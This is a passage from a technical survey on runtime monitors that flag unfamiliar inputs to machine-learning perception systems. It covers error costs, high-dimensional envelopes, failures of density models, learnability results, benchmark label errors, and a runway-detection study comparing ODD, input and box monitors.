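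The second application is harder. The region should contain only attack traffic, which hides data in requests for internet addresses. Reducing the radius left 1.1% of ordinary traffic inside the region, and refitting left 0.8%. The article also reports "% safe" figures of 80% and 85%, which are the share of points inside the region that were attacks. If the test set contained equal numbers of attacks and ordinary samples, these figures would mean that only about 4% of attacks were inside the final region.

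The word "statistical" matters because a count of zero applies only to the examples tested. Zero among 1,000 independent unsafe examples would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the examples were not used to choose the region, but both procedures use test points to decide when to stop. The limit also doesn't cover kinds of unsafe input that are absent from the examples.

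### Unequal costs of the two errors

Eliminating one kind of error makes sense only if it is far more costly than the other. In general, a designer can weigh the two. Garov and Chaudhuri define the overall risk of a detector as its two error rates weighted by how common familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. Adding a cost for each error gives the expected cost per input at a threshold t:

(1 − π) × c_F × F(t) + π × c_M × M(t)

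Here π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, F and M are the false-alarm and miss rates, and c_F and c_M are the costs of one false alarm and one miss. Raising the threshold slightly makes F fall in proportion to f(t), the density of familiar inputs at that score, and makes M rise in proportion to g(t), the density of unfamiliar ones. At the best threshold the two effects cancel, so

g(t)/f(t) = (1 − π)c_F / (π c_M)

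For example, suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0, those of unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then

t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − π)c_F / (π c_M)]

The table shows the result when one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
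|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |

If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best monitor misses half of the unfamiliar inputs, because they are so rare. The calculation depends on π and g, which the designer usually does not know. If the unfamiliar inputs are closer to the training data and their scores average 2 instead of 3, a threshold of 1.50 misses 31% of them instead of 6.7%. The false-alarm rate does not change, so the designer could not detect the error from familiar data.

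The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response and on how long the system is then unavailable. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash, while a small reduction in speed delays the journey by a few seconds. A monitor can therefore use more than one threshold, as in the graded warning zones that Christensen and colleagues suggest. With the scores in the table, the car could increase its following distance when the score exceeds 1.5 and hand over to the driver only when it exceeds 3. The designer can set both thresholds from the same calibration scores, with a separate limit on the false-alarm rate for each.

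## Why a tight envelope is hard to build

Calibration can bring any region's false-alarm rate within the budget, but a region with the wrong shape then accepts many unfamiliar inputs. A tight envelope encloses little empty space and still accepts new familiar inputs. These requirements pull against each other, because enlarging a region adds empty space and shrinking it excludes familiar inputs. With many features, a single region can fail both, enclosing too much empty space while still rejecting new familiar inputs.

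### Empty space and excluded inputs

Suppose the familiar inputs fill a ball evenly, and the designer encloses the ball in the smallest box that holds it. With two features, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of its square. With ten features, the ball fills 0.25% of the box, because a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a volume of π⁵/120, or about 2.55, and the box around it has a volume of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

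A box can also exclude new familiar inputs, because small chances of falling outside on each feature add up. If it runs from the lowest to the highest value of each of d independent features over n training inputs, it accepts a new input with probability

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

The table gives both quantities, with n = 1,000 for the last column. The columns describe different data, because the features of points in a ball are not independent.

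| Number of features | Fraction of the box that a ball fills | Chance that the box accepts a new familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 98% |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 82% |
| 512 | 2 × 10⁻⁵³⁴ | 36% |

A box can reject many familiar inputs even though it is almost entirely empty. This happens, for example, when 512 independent features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A box fitted to 1,000 inputs then extends about 3.2 to either side of the centre on each feature and rejects 64% of new familiar inputs. Familiar inputs lie close to √512, or 22.6, from the centre, while a random point in the box is typically about 42 away. A ball of radius 25 would accept over 99.9% of familiar inputs with less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of the box's volume.

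Enlarging the box makes it reject fewer familiar inputs but leaves more room for unfamiliar ones. To accept 99% of new inputs, the box must extend about 4.3 to either side instead of 3.2, which multiplies its volume by more than 10⁶⁰. Fitting the box to about 100,000 training inputs would have much the same effect, because the extremes of the data move outwards as more inputs are added.

Real features are usually correlated, so fewer familiar inputs fall outside the box than this calculation suggests. If all 512 features rose and fell together perfectly, a new input would be outside the limits on all of them or on none, and the box would accept 99.8% of familiar inputs, as it would with a single feature. With weaker correlation, an input that exceeds one limit is still more likely to exceed others, so fewer inputs account for the same number of exceeded limits. But correlation also leaves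 more of the box empty. If two features are always equal, the data lie along the diagonal of a square, and the rest of the square is empty.

Splitting the data into clusters removes some of this space, but each box is then fitted to fewer inputs. The CIFAR-10 boxes of Yahiaoui and colleagues hold about 71 images each. With 192 independent features, such a box would accept less than 1% of new images from its own cluster. This is a strong reason to count how many features fall outside the box, as their method does, instead of raising an alarm at the first one.

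### The convex hull in many dimensions

The convex hull lies inside the box, so it encloses less empty space but excludes more familiar inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested how often new images fall inside the hull of the training images. They represented each image by 10, 20 or 30 features, chosen at random from the 512 that a network trained on ImageNet produces. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull.

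| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 50,000 training inputs and 30 independent features, a box would still accept 99.9% of new inputs. The hull does much worse because it can exclude a point whose features each have ordinary values but in an unusual combination.

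In high dimensions, nearly all points are near the edge of the data, as the appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. In a ball of radius 1, the outer layer of thickness 0.05 holds 1 − 0.95ᵈ of the volume, which is 10% in two dimensions and 99.4% in a hundred. A new point in that layer is inside the convex hull of the training data only if training points surround it on every side. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly in a ball, the number needed grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

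Correlation helps the hull less than it helps the box. Stretching or tilting the data changes the hull in the same way, so a new point that was outside stays outside. Correlation makes a difference only if it is perfect, so that the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When the data stayed in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number of training points needed. That number still grew exponentially when the data lay along a bent one-dimensional path that turned into every dimension. New images may therefore fall outside the hull even if images vary in only a few underlying ways.

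The result makes the hull useless as an envelope for such features, because it would reject almost every familiar input. Balestriero and colleagues point out that networks are highly accurate on test images even though nearly all of them are outside the hull, and conclude that being outside is not a sign of poor generalisation. Inputs outside the hull can also be close to the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds test images outside the hull even with 64 features, but describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". A nearest-neighbour score can still accept a point just outside the hull.

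### Densities that rank house numbers above the training data

An estimate of the density of familiar inputs can follow bends and gaps in the data. The region where this estimate exceeds a threshold is the smallest region that holds the same share of the estimated probability. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, can estimate the density of whole images. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever an image's estimated density is low.

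Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

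The same thing happened with handwritten digits after training on clothing, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest density to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

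Nalisnick and colleagues explain the ranking by comparing the pixels' averages and variances. Take a simple model in which each of d pixels follows its own bell curve with variance σ². For images with the same average pixel values but variance s², the average log-density is

constant − (d/2) × s²/σ²

Images whose pixel values have lower variance get higher density. The average pixel values of house numbers are similar to those of CIFAR-10, but their variances are between 11% and 21% lower in the three colour channels. An approximation for a restricted version of Glow predicts that house numbers will get higher density than CIFAR-10, whatever the model's parameters. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their density.

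Fog makes camera frames greyer, so a density model trained on clear-day pixels might assign a higher density to a foggy frame than to a clear one. A monitor that flagged only low densities would then not flag the foggy frame.

### The typical set

One explanation is that even a correct density can be high where familiar inputs almost never occur. For a bell curve with d independent features, density is highest at the centre, but the volume at distance r grows as rᵈ⁻¹, so most of the probability is in a thin shell at a distance of about √d. For d = 3,072, nearly all points lie between 53 and 58 from the centre. Points near the centre practically never occur, even though the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than in the shell.

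This shell is an example of a *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test raises an alarm if

|−(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training inputs, and held-out familiar inputs determine ε. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged when used with Glow. It flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

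| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The 25 frames a camera records in under a second are nearly identical, so they give much less evidence than 25 independent images. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar densities. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With another type of model, trained on images of clothing, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 images of letters.

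*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes a test for single images. A flow converts each image into thousands of numbers. If the image is familiar, these numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve, and there are enough of them to check this from one image.

The typical set is consistent with the proof that level sets have the smallest volume. A level set of the bell curve includes the centre, but this adds almost no volume. With 3,072 features, a ball of radius 50 has less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 57. Volume is a poor proxy for the miss rate here because, under the typical-set explanation, house numbers are concentrated in the inner region, which contributes almost nothing to the volume.

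### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation, which requires house numbers to be possible, though rare, under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10. They consider this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from a source of animal and vehicle images, even with unlimited samples. If they are right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong.

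They also point out that if the two sources overlap, no monitor can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model of the familiar data can do better than a perfect one. When the unfamiliar source is known, the best score is the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of familiar inputs and q is the density of unfamiliar inputs. A flawed estimate of p that happened to be proportional to this ratio would be a better score than the true p.

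An identity that *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) takes as its starting point helps to separate the two explanations. For familiar images from P, unfamiliar ones from Q and a model m, the average log-density of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m)

H is entropy, which is lower for simpler images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits each source. The monitor works only if the total is positive. If house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, H(Q) − H(P) is negative. If house numbers are also impossible under P, a perfect model would make KL(Q‖m) infinite and the total positive. The measured total was negative, so under that assumption the model must be imperfect. If the sources overlap, KL(Q‖m) can be finite and the total negative even for a perfect model.

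The error can be small. Suppose a model were perfect except that it produced a house number one time in a thousand. Its average log-density on familiar images would fall by only 0.001, which no ordinary test would detect. But house numbers could still have a far higher density than familiar images, because their rarity would divide their density by only 1,000, and the densities of simple and complex images differ by much more than that.

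*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) finds that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels rather than what a picture shows. It suggests that such errors arise because these correlations are much the same in all kinds of images. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that a more general version of the typicality test works well with existing models, and argues that the earlier failures are therefore not clear evidence that the models are faulty.

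Better density estimates have not reliably improved detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) started with the bell-curve model behind the class-based Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its fitted covariance with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. At each step, the model described familiar data less well but detected unfamiliar images better. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports better detection from partly trained generative models, using a score computed layer by layer. One would expect these results if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, at least in the features used, but they don't rule out estimation error in the original experiments.

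### Density depends on the coordinates

A perfect density model would still not settle which inputs are unusual, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If a designer replaces a feature x with f(x), where f is smooth and invertible, no information is lost, but the density changes:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. For example, suppose the brightness x of familiar frames lies between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The table compares a dark frame with a bright one on three scales.

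| Scale | Density at brightness 0.1 | Density at brightness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

On the original scale, the bright frame is nine times as dense as the dark one. On the squared scale they are equally dense, and on the cubed scale the dark frame is nine times as dense as the bright one. A density threshold would therefore flag dark frames on the original scale and bright frames on the cubed scale. The typicality test also depends on the scale. It can't distinguish between frames on the squared scale, because every frame there has a density of exactly 1.

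Le Lan and Dinh prove that a designer can give the inputs almost any ranking by density by choosing a suitable change of coordinates. Such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution. Designers rarely do this on purpose, but camera settings and image processing also transform the data, usually for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

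Changing coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one. If unfamiliar inputs had zero density under the familiar distribution, as Zhang and colleagues assume, a perfect model would exclude them in any coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh reply that this separation is fragile, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the familiar images gives every image a positive density.

One recommendation is to compare the density with that of a chosen background distribution. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. To choose the background, the designer has to state how unfamiliar inputs are likely to be distributed. A plain density threshold also makes such an assumption, because it is equivalent to comparing against a background spread evenly over whatever coordinates the designer uses.

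In practice, choosing better coordinates can also be enough to make density a usable score. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model, another kind of generative model, to features from pretrained encoders instead of pixels. Its density performed as well as leading detection methods. However, the score inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the features, including any feature collapse.

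### Conditions for learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score, some unfamiliar source produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar one, so a monitor using that score can tell the two apart no better than chance. Suppose familiar inputs have two features and follow a round bell curve, and the score is an input's distance from the centre. If unfamiliar inputs have the same spread of distances but all lie in one direction, their scores will have the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates this result and tracks several statistics instead of one. Extra statistics make such a match less likely, but the theorem also applies to any single score computed from them.

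Fang and colleagues ask when a designer can learn a good monitor from familiar data alone. Their main condition, stated here for a monitor that only accepts or rejects, concerns the family of monitors from which the designer chooses:

lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest false-alarm rate + π × lowest miss rate

Here π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and each minimum is taken separately over the whole family. The condition means that one monitor can be the best at both tasks. If only one pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources is possible, detection is learnable exactly when the condition holds. The condition is still necessary if π is unknown and many pairs are possible, but it may not be enough.

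The condition usually fails when the sources overlap. If the family contains a monitor that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, the right-hand side is zero, because the first has no false alarms and the second has no misses. But if some snowy frames have the same features as some clear ones, no single monitor avoids both errors, so the left-hand side is positive.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable if some monitor in the family makes no errors and the family is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a counterexample in which inputs have a single feature between 0 and 1, and each monitor in the family rejects exactly one value. If all unfamiliar inputs share one value that no familiar input has, the monitor that rejects that value makes no errors. But a learner can't tell from familiar data which value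 to reject, because any finite sample misses infinitely many values.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a total error below π(1 − π) if the only assumption is that the sources do not overlap. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 0.99%, compared with 1% for a monitor that accepts everything. The next table shows which further assumptions are enough.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with enough data | Sufficient amount of data known in advance |
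|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of known width between the sources | yes | only if the familiar region has a known size limit |
| A smooth density for one of the sources | yes | only if the familiar region has a known size limit |
| A convex familiar region | not with two or more features | not with two or more features |
| A convex familiar region, with no probability concentrated on its surface | yes | not with two or more features |

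If the familiar region is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training inputs, so using the hull as the envelope never causes a miss. But the hull may be much too small. In an example from Garov and Chaudhuri, the familiar region is a disc, and nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on its edge. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it excludes nearly all new inputs, even with just two features. Convexity is also a strong assumption. It fails, for instance, if open-road and tunnel frames occupy two separate discs.

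A monitor that updates itself after deployment faces a further limit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two situations. In one, familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly, so more of them have high scores. In the other, familiar inputs are unchanged, but a share π of the stream consists of unfamiliar inputs with those same high scores. The monitor receives identical data in both cases. If it must keep its false-alarm rate at α after harmless drift, the share of those unfamiliar inputs that it can catch is at most

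α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α and π both at 5%, this is 51%, although the original fixed threshold would have caught all of them. But in the paper's drift tests, the fixed threshold produced up to four times the permitted false-alarm rate, while an adaptive method designed around the theorem never exceeded the limit by more than 10%.

### Near unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect, judging by the difference between near and far benchmark scores. One reason is that detecting them requires a lot of training data. A monitor that relies on a gap of width τ accepts only inputs within τ of a training input, so it needs training inputs spaced about τ apart throughout the familiar region. With d features, halving τ multiplies the number of training inputs required by roughly 2ᵈ, or 4 with two features and about 1,000 with ten.

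A near input may also differ from familiar ones in only a few features, and ordinary variation in the others can hide the difference. Suppose 512 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the squared distance from the average. Familiar inputs score 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. An unfamiliar input shifted by 4 in one feature scores only 16 more on average. The AUROC is about 0.64, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the monitor misses about 87% of these inputs. A monitor that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC above 0.99, but the designer doesn't know in advance which feature will shift.

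For some images, even a person needs expert knowledge to decide what is familiar. ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but not for northern elephant seals. One difference between them is that elephant seals have no external ears. Differences in pose, lighting and background between photographs of sea lions can be far larger than this one.

### Familiar objects in the test images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that many images in collections used to test detectors are wrongly labelled as unfamiliar. They inspected 400 random images from each collection and counted an image as unfamiliar only if it showed no object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background. The last column of the table is the AUROC a perfect monitor would get if it scored the wrongly labelled images like other familiar ones.

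| Collection | Images with a familiar object | AUROC of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.703 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.715 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.792 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.872 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.899 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.988 |

Some of the overlap comes from the class names. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has one called "hay". In other cases, the picture contains a familiar object, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped". Barkley and colleagues' large encoder reached 0.865 on SSB-hard, above the limit in the table. But their familiar images covered only 200 classes, so fewer of the test images would have contained a familiar object.

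These errors can penalise better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background. This counted as a miss, although oranges are a familiar class. A weaker network mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as a successful detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the wrongly labelled images, measured miss rates fell, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis distance improved more than softmax confidence did, so the errors had also made the difference between methods look smaller.

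They then built a cleaner collection, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked collection, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. On NINCO, many detectors did not consistently outperform softmax confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, partly to imitate camera failures. Surprisingly many detectors failed to flag these, particularly some that did well on natural images, so a good result on near inputs does not guarantee one on far inputs.

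Whether these labels are wrong depends on what the monitor is for. It should flag a hayfield image from Places if its purpose is to detect images from a different source, but not if its purpose is to reject objects outside the classifier's classes, because hay is one of those classes. A monitor that responds to differences in camera, framing or background will score better on the first task than on the second.

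## How unfamiliar inputs differ from inputs the model gets wrong

A third possible use of a monitor is to reject inputs that the model gets wrong. An envelope can do this only indirectly, and how well it works depends on how much three regions overlap.

### The ODD, the familiar region and the model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the region that engineers specify. EASA's *Concept Paper*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats it as a framework both for collecting training data and for monitoring data in operation. The region of familiar inputs depends on the data that the makers actually collected. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

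D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. The scope belongs to one particular model. Two networks trained on the same data have the same familiar region but make different mistakes, so their scopes differ. Nobody can map a scope completely, because that would take the correct answer for every possible input.

Suppose the car's ODD is motorways in clear daytime weather, and the makers' clear-day footage also includes some country roads. Every combination of the three regions can then occur:

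| New frame and the model's answer | In the ODD | Familiar | In the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a sunny motorway, "vehicle ahead" | yes | yes | yes |
| Distant grey car against grey tarmac, "clear road" | yes | yes | no |
| Lorry of a completely new design, "vehicle ahead" | yes | no | yes |
| Overturned trailer in bright sun, "clear road" | yes | no | no |
| Car on a country road, "vehicle ahead" | no | yes | yes |
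| Tractor half hidden by a hedge on a country road, "clear road" | no | yes | no |
| Car in thin fog, "vehicle ahead" | no | no | yes |
| Car in thick fog, "clear road" | no | no | no |

A perfect envelope would reproduce the "familiar" column. It would accept the grey car and the tractor, which the model misses, and reject the new lorry and the car in thin fog, which the model recognises.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in another sense, for inputs where the network's internal features lack the content that its predictions have been shown to rely on. A monitor can check for this content without knowing the correct answer, but the network could still give a wrong answer when the content is present.

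### Unfamiliarity as a proxy for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for detecting the model's errors, and that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. One reason they give is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The figures don't show at which step the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

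They also asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They simulated one using the known labels, with two network designs and 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new classes, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and some were adversarial, or altered deliberately to fool the network. When the images showed new classes, every alarm was justified, because the network could not label them correctly. But the detector missed the network's errors on familiar images, so the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. With altered images it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

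This share depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and every image from a new class. On 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images from new classes, it makes 10,630 errors, and the perfect detector catches 94% of them. If only 100 images are from new classes, the network makes 730 errors and the detector catches 14%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may be on familiar inputs, where an envelope gives no warning.

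The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues. The boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors, but they had no such clear lead in catching unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

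*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data can lie partly outside the model scope. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers fitted the boxes without the misclassified images, as Henzinger and colleagues had done, the average share of errors that the boxes caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. This small gain requires no extra computation at runtime.

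### Detectors that measure something else

Guérin and colleagues object to unfamiliarity as the target, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that most detectors don't measure unfamiliarity, that is, whether an input comes from a different source. Detectors that use a classifier's features measure whether those features are unusual, and detectors that use its confidence measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

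In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. But the Mahalanobis distance in its features separated these familiar pictures from pictures of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', an example of feature collapse.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, although a real designer would not have examples of both. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet-1K from the hand-checked ImageNet-OOD collection stayed below 0.95. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved detection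 with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

A network can have low confidence on a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, and the network may be unsure which one to name. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. By Guérin and colleagues' criterion, however, rejecting a familiar photograph is useful if the network names the wrong object, because the monitor has caught an error.

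The 2025 paper also questions whether flagging is the right aim when the change is mild. A hospital may prefer a model that still works on scans from another hospital's machines over one that flags them as different. The two aims can conflict. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on outside images improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

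### Answers that nobody has checked

One reply to Guérin and colleagues is that unfamiliar inputs deserve an alarm even if the model often gets them right, because nobody has verified its accuracy on them. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for designing and testing monitors, likewise treats a network's answer to an unfamiliar input as unreliable, however confident the network is. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) add that a guarantee of performance on new data assumes that operational inputs follow the distribution the developers identified.

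Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put this reasoning into a formula. There are infinitely many inputs outside the intended conditions, and no test can sample them representatively. They therefore assume the worst and set the probability of failure there to 1:

p(failure) ≤ p_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out

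Here p_in is the failure probability within the intended conditions, which testing can estimate, and p_out is the share of inputs that come from outside those conditions. In their example, a component recognises stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. If 0.05% of its inputs come from elsewhere, perhaps because the car has crossed into France, p_in must be at most 0.15%. The component may well recognise French stop signs, but the calculation counts every input from outside Germany as a failure.

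Strictly, this supports flagging inputs outside the tested conditions. Those conditions match the region around the training inputs only if the test data come from the same source as the training data, as they often do.

The two positions are partly compatible. When designers have labelled examples, they can count the model's errors, and a monitor that catches unfamiliar inputs but not errors is a poor one. They have no labelled examples of conditions that nobody foresaw, so a monitor's good score for catching errors in other conditions is weak evidence that it will work in unforeseen ones. The dispute is about how to treat a correct answer to an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues count rejecting it as a false alarm, while in the reply's view the system had no good reason to trust it.

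A system can also check for both problems. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for familiarity and another for the likelihood that the answer is correct, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if both scores are high enough. On a given test set, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single one, because the designer can set either threshold low enough to accept everything. The familiarity score helps a good deal when unfamiliar images are far from the training data, but very little when they are near it.

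### Runway detection with three monitors

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a separate monitor for each region, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images came from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and were generated with Google Earth Studio.

The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone", which limits six variables. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along the approach, on a path sloping down at 2.2° to 3.8°, and tilted sideways by no more than 10°. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 original training images, or 64%, met these requirements. A network trained on the full set would have been familiar with many conditions outside the ODD. The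 researchers removed the other 36%, then trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

The three monitors use different information:

- **The ODD monitor** checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the six limits of the landing cone. It doesn't look at the image, and it ignores the weather because the dataset doesn't record it.
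- **The input monitor** measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a distribution to each property over the training images and rejects an image if any property is too extreme, for instance in the outermost 1%.
- **The box monitor** checks the network's activations for each runway it detects against boxes fitted to correct detections.

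Dario and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution monitor" only for input monitors. They call any method that uses the network's activations or outputs a model-scope monitor, because an unusual activation may come from either an unusual image or the network's error on an ordinary one. By that definition, many of the feature-based envelopes in earlier sections are model-scope monitors.

The main test used 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The researchers counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together. They then used three measures, each a share of all n images:

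- Safety gain = (images the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (images the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / n
- Availability cost = (images the network gets right and the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up, apart from rounding, to the network's error rate of 20.2%, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

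| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
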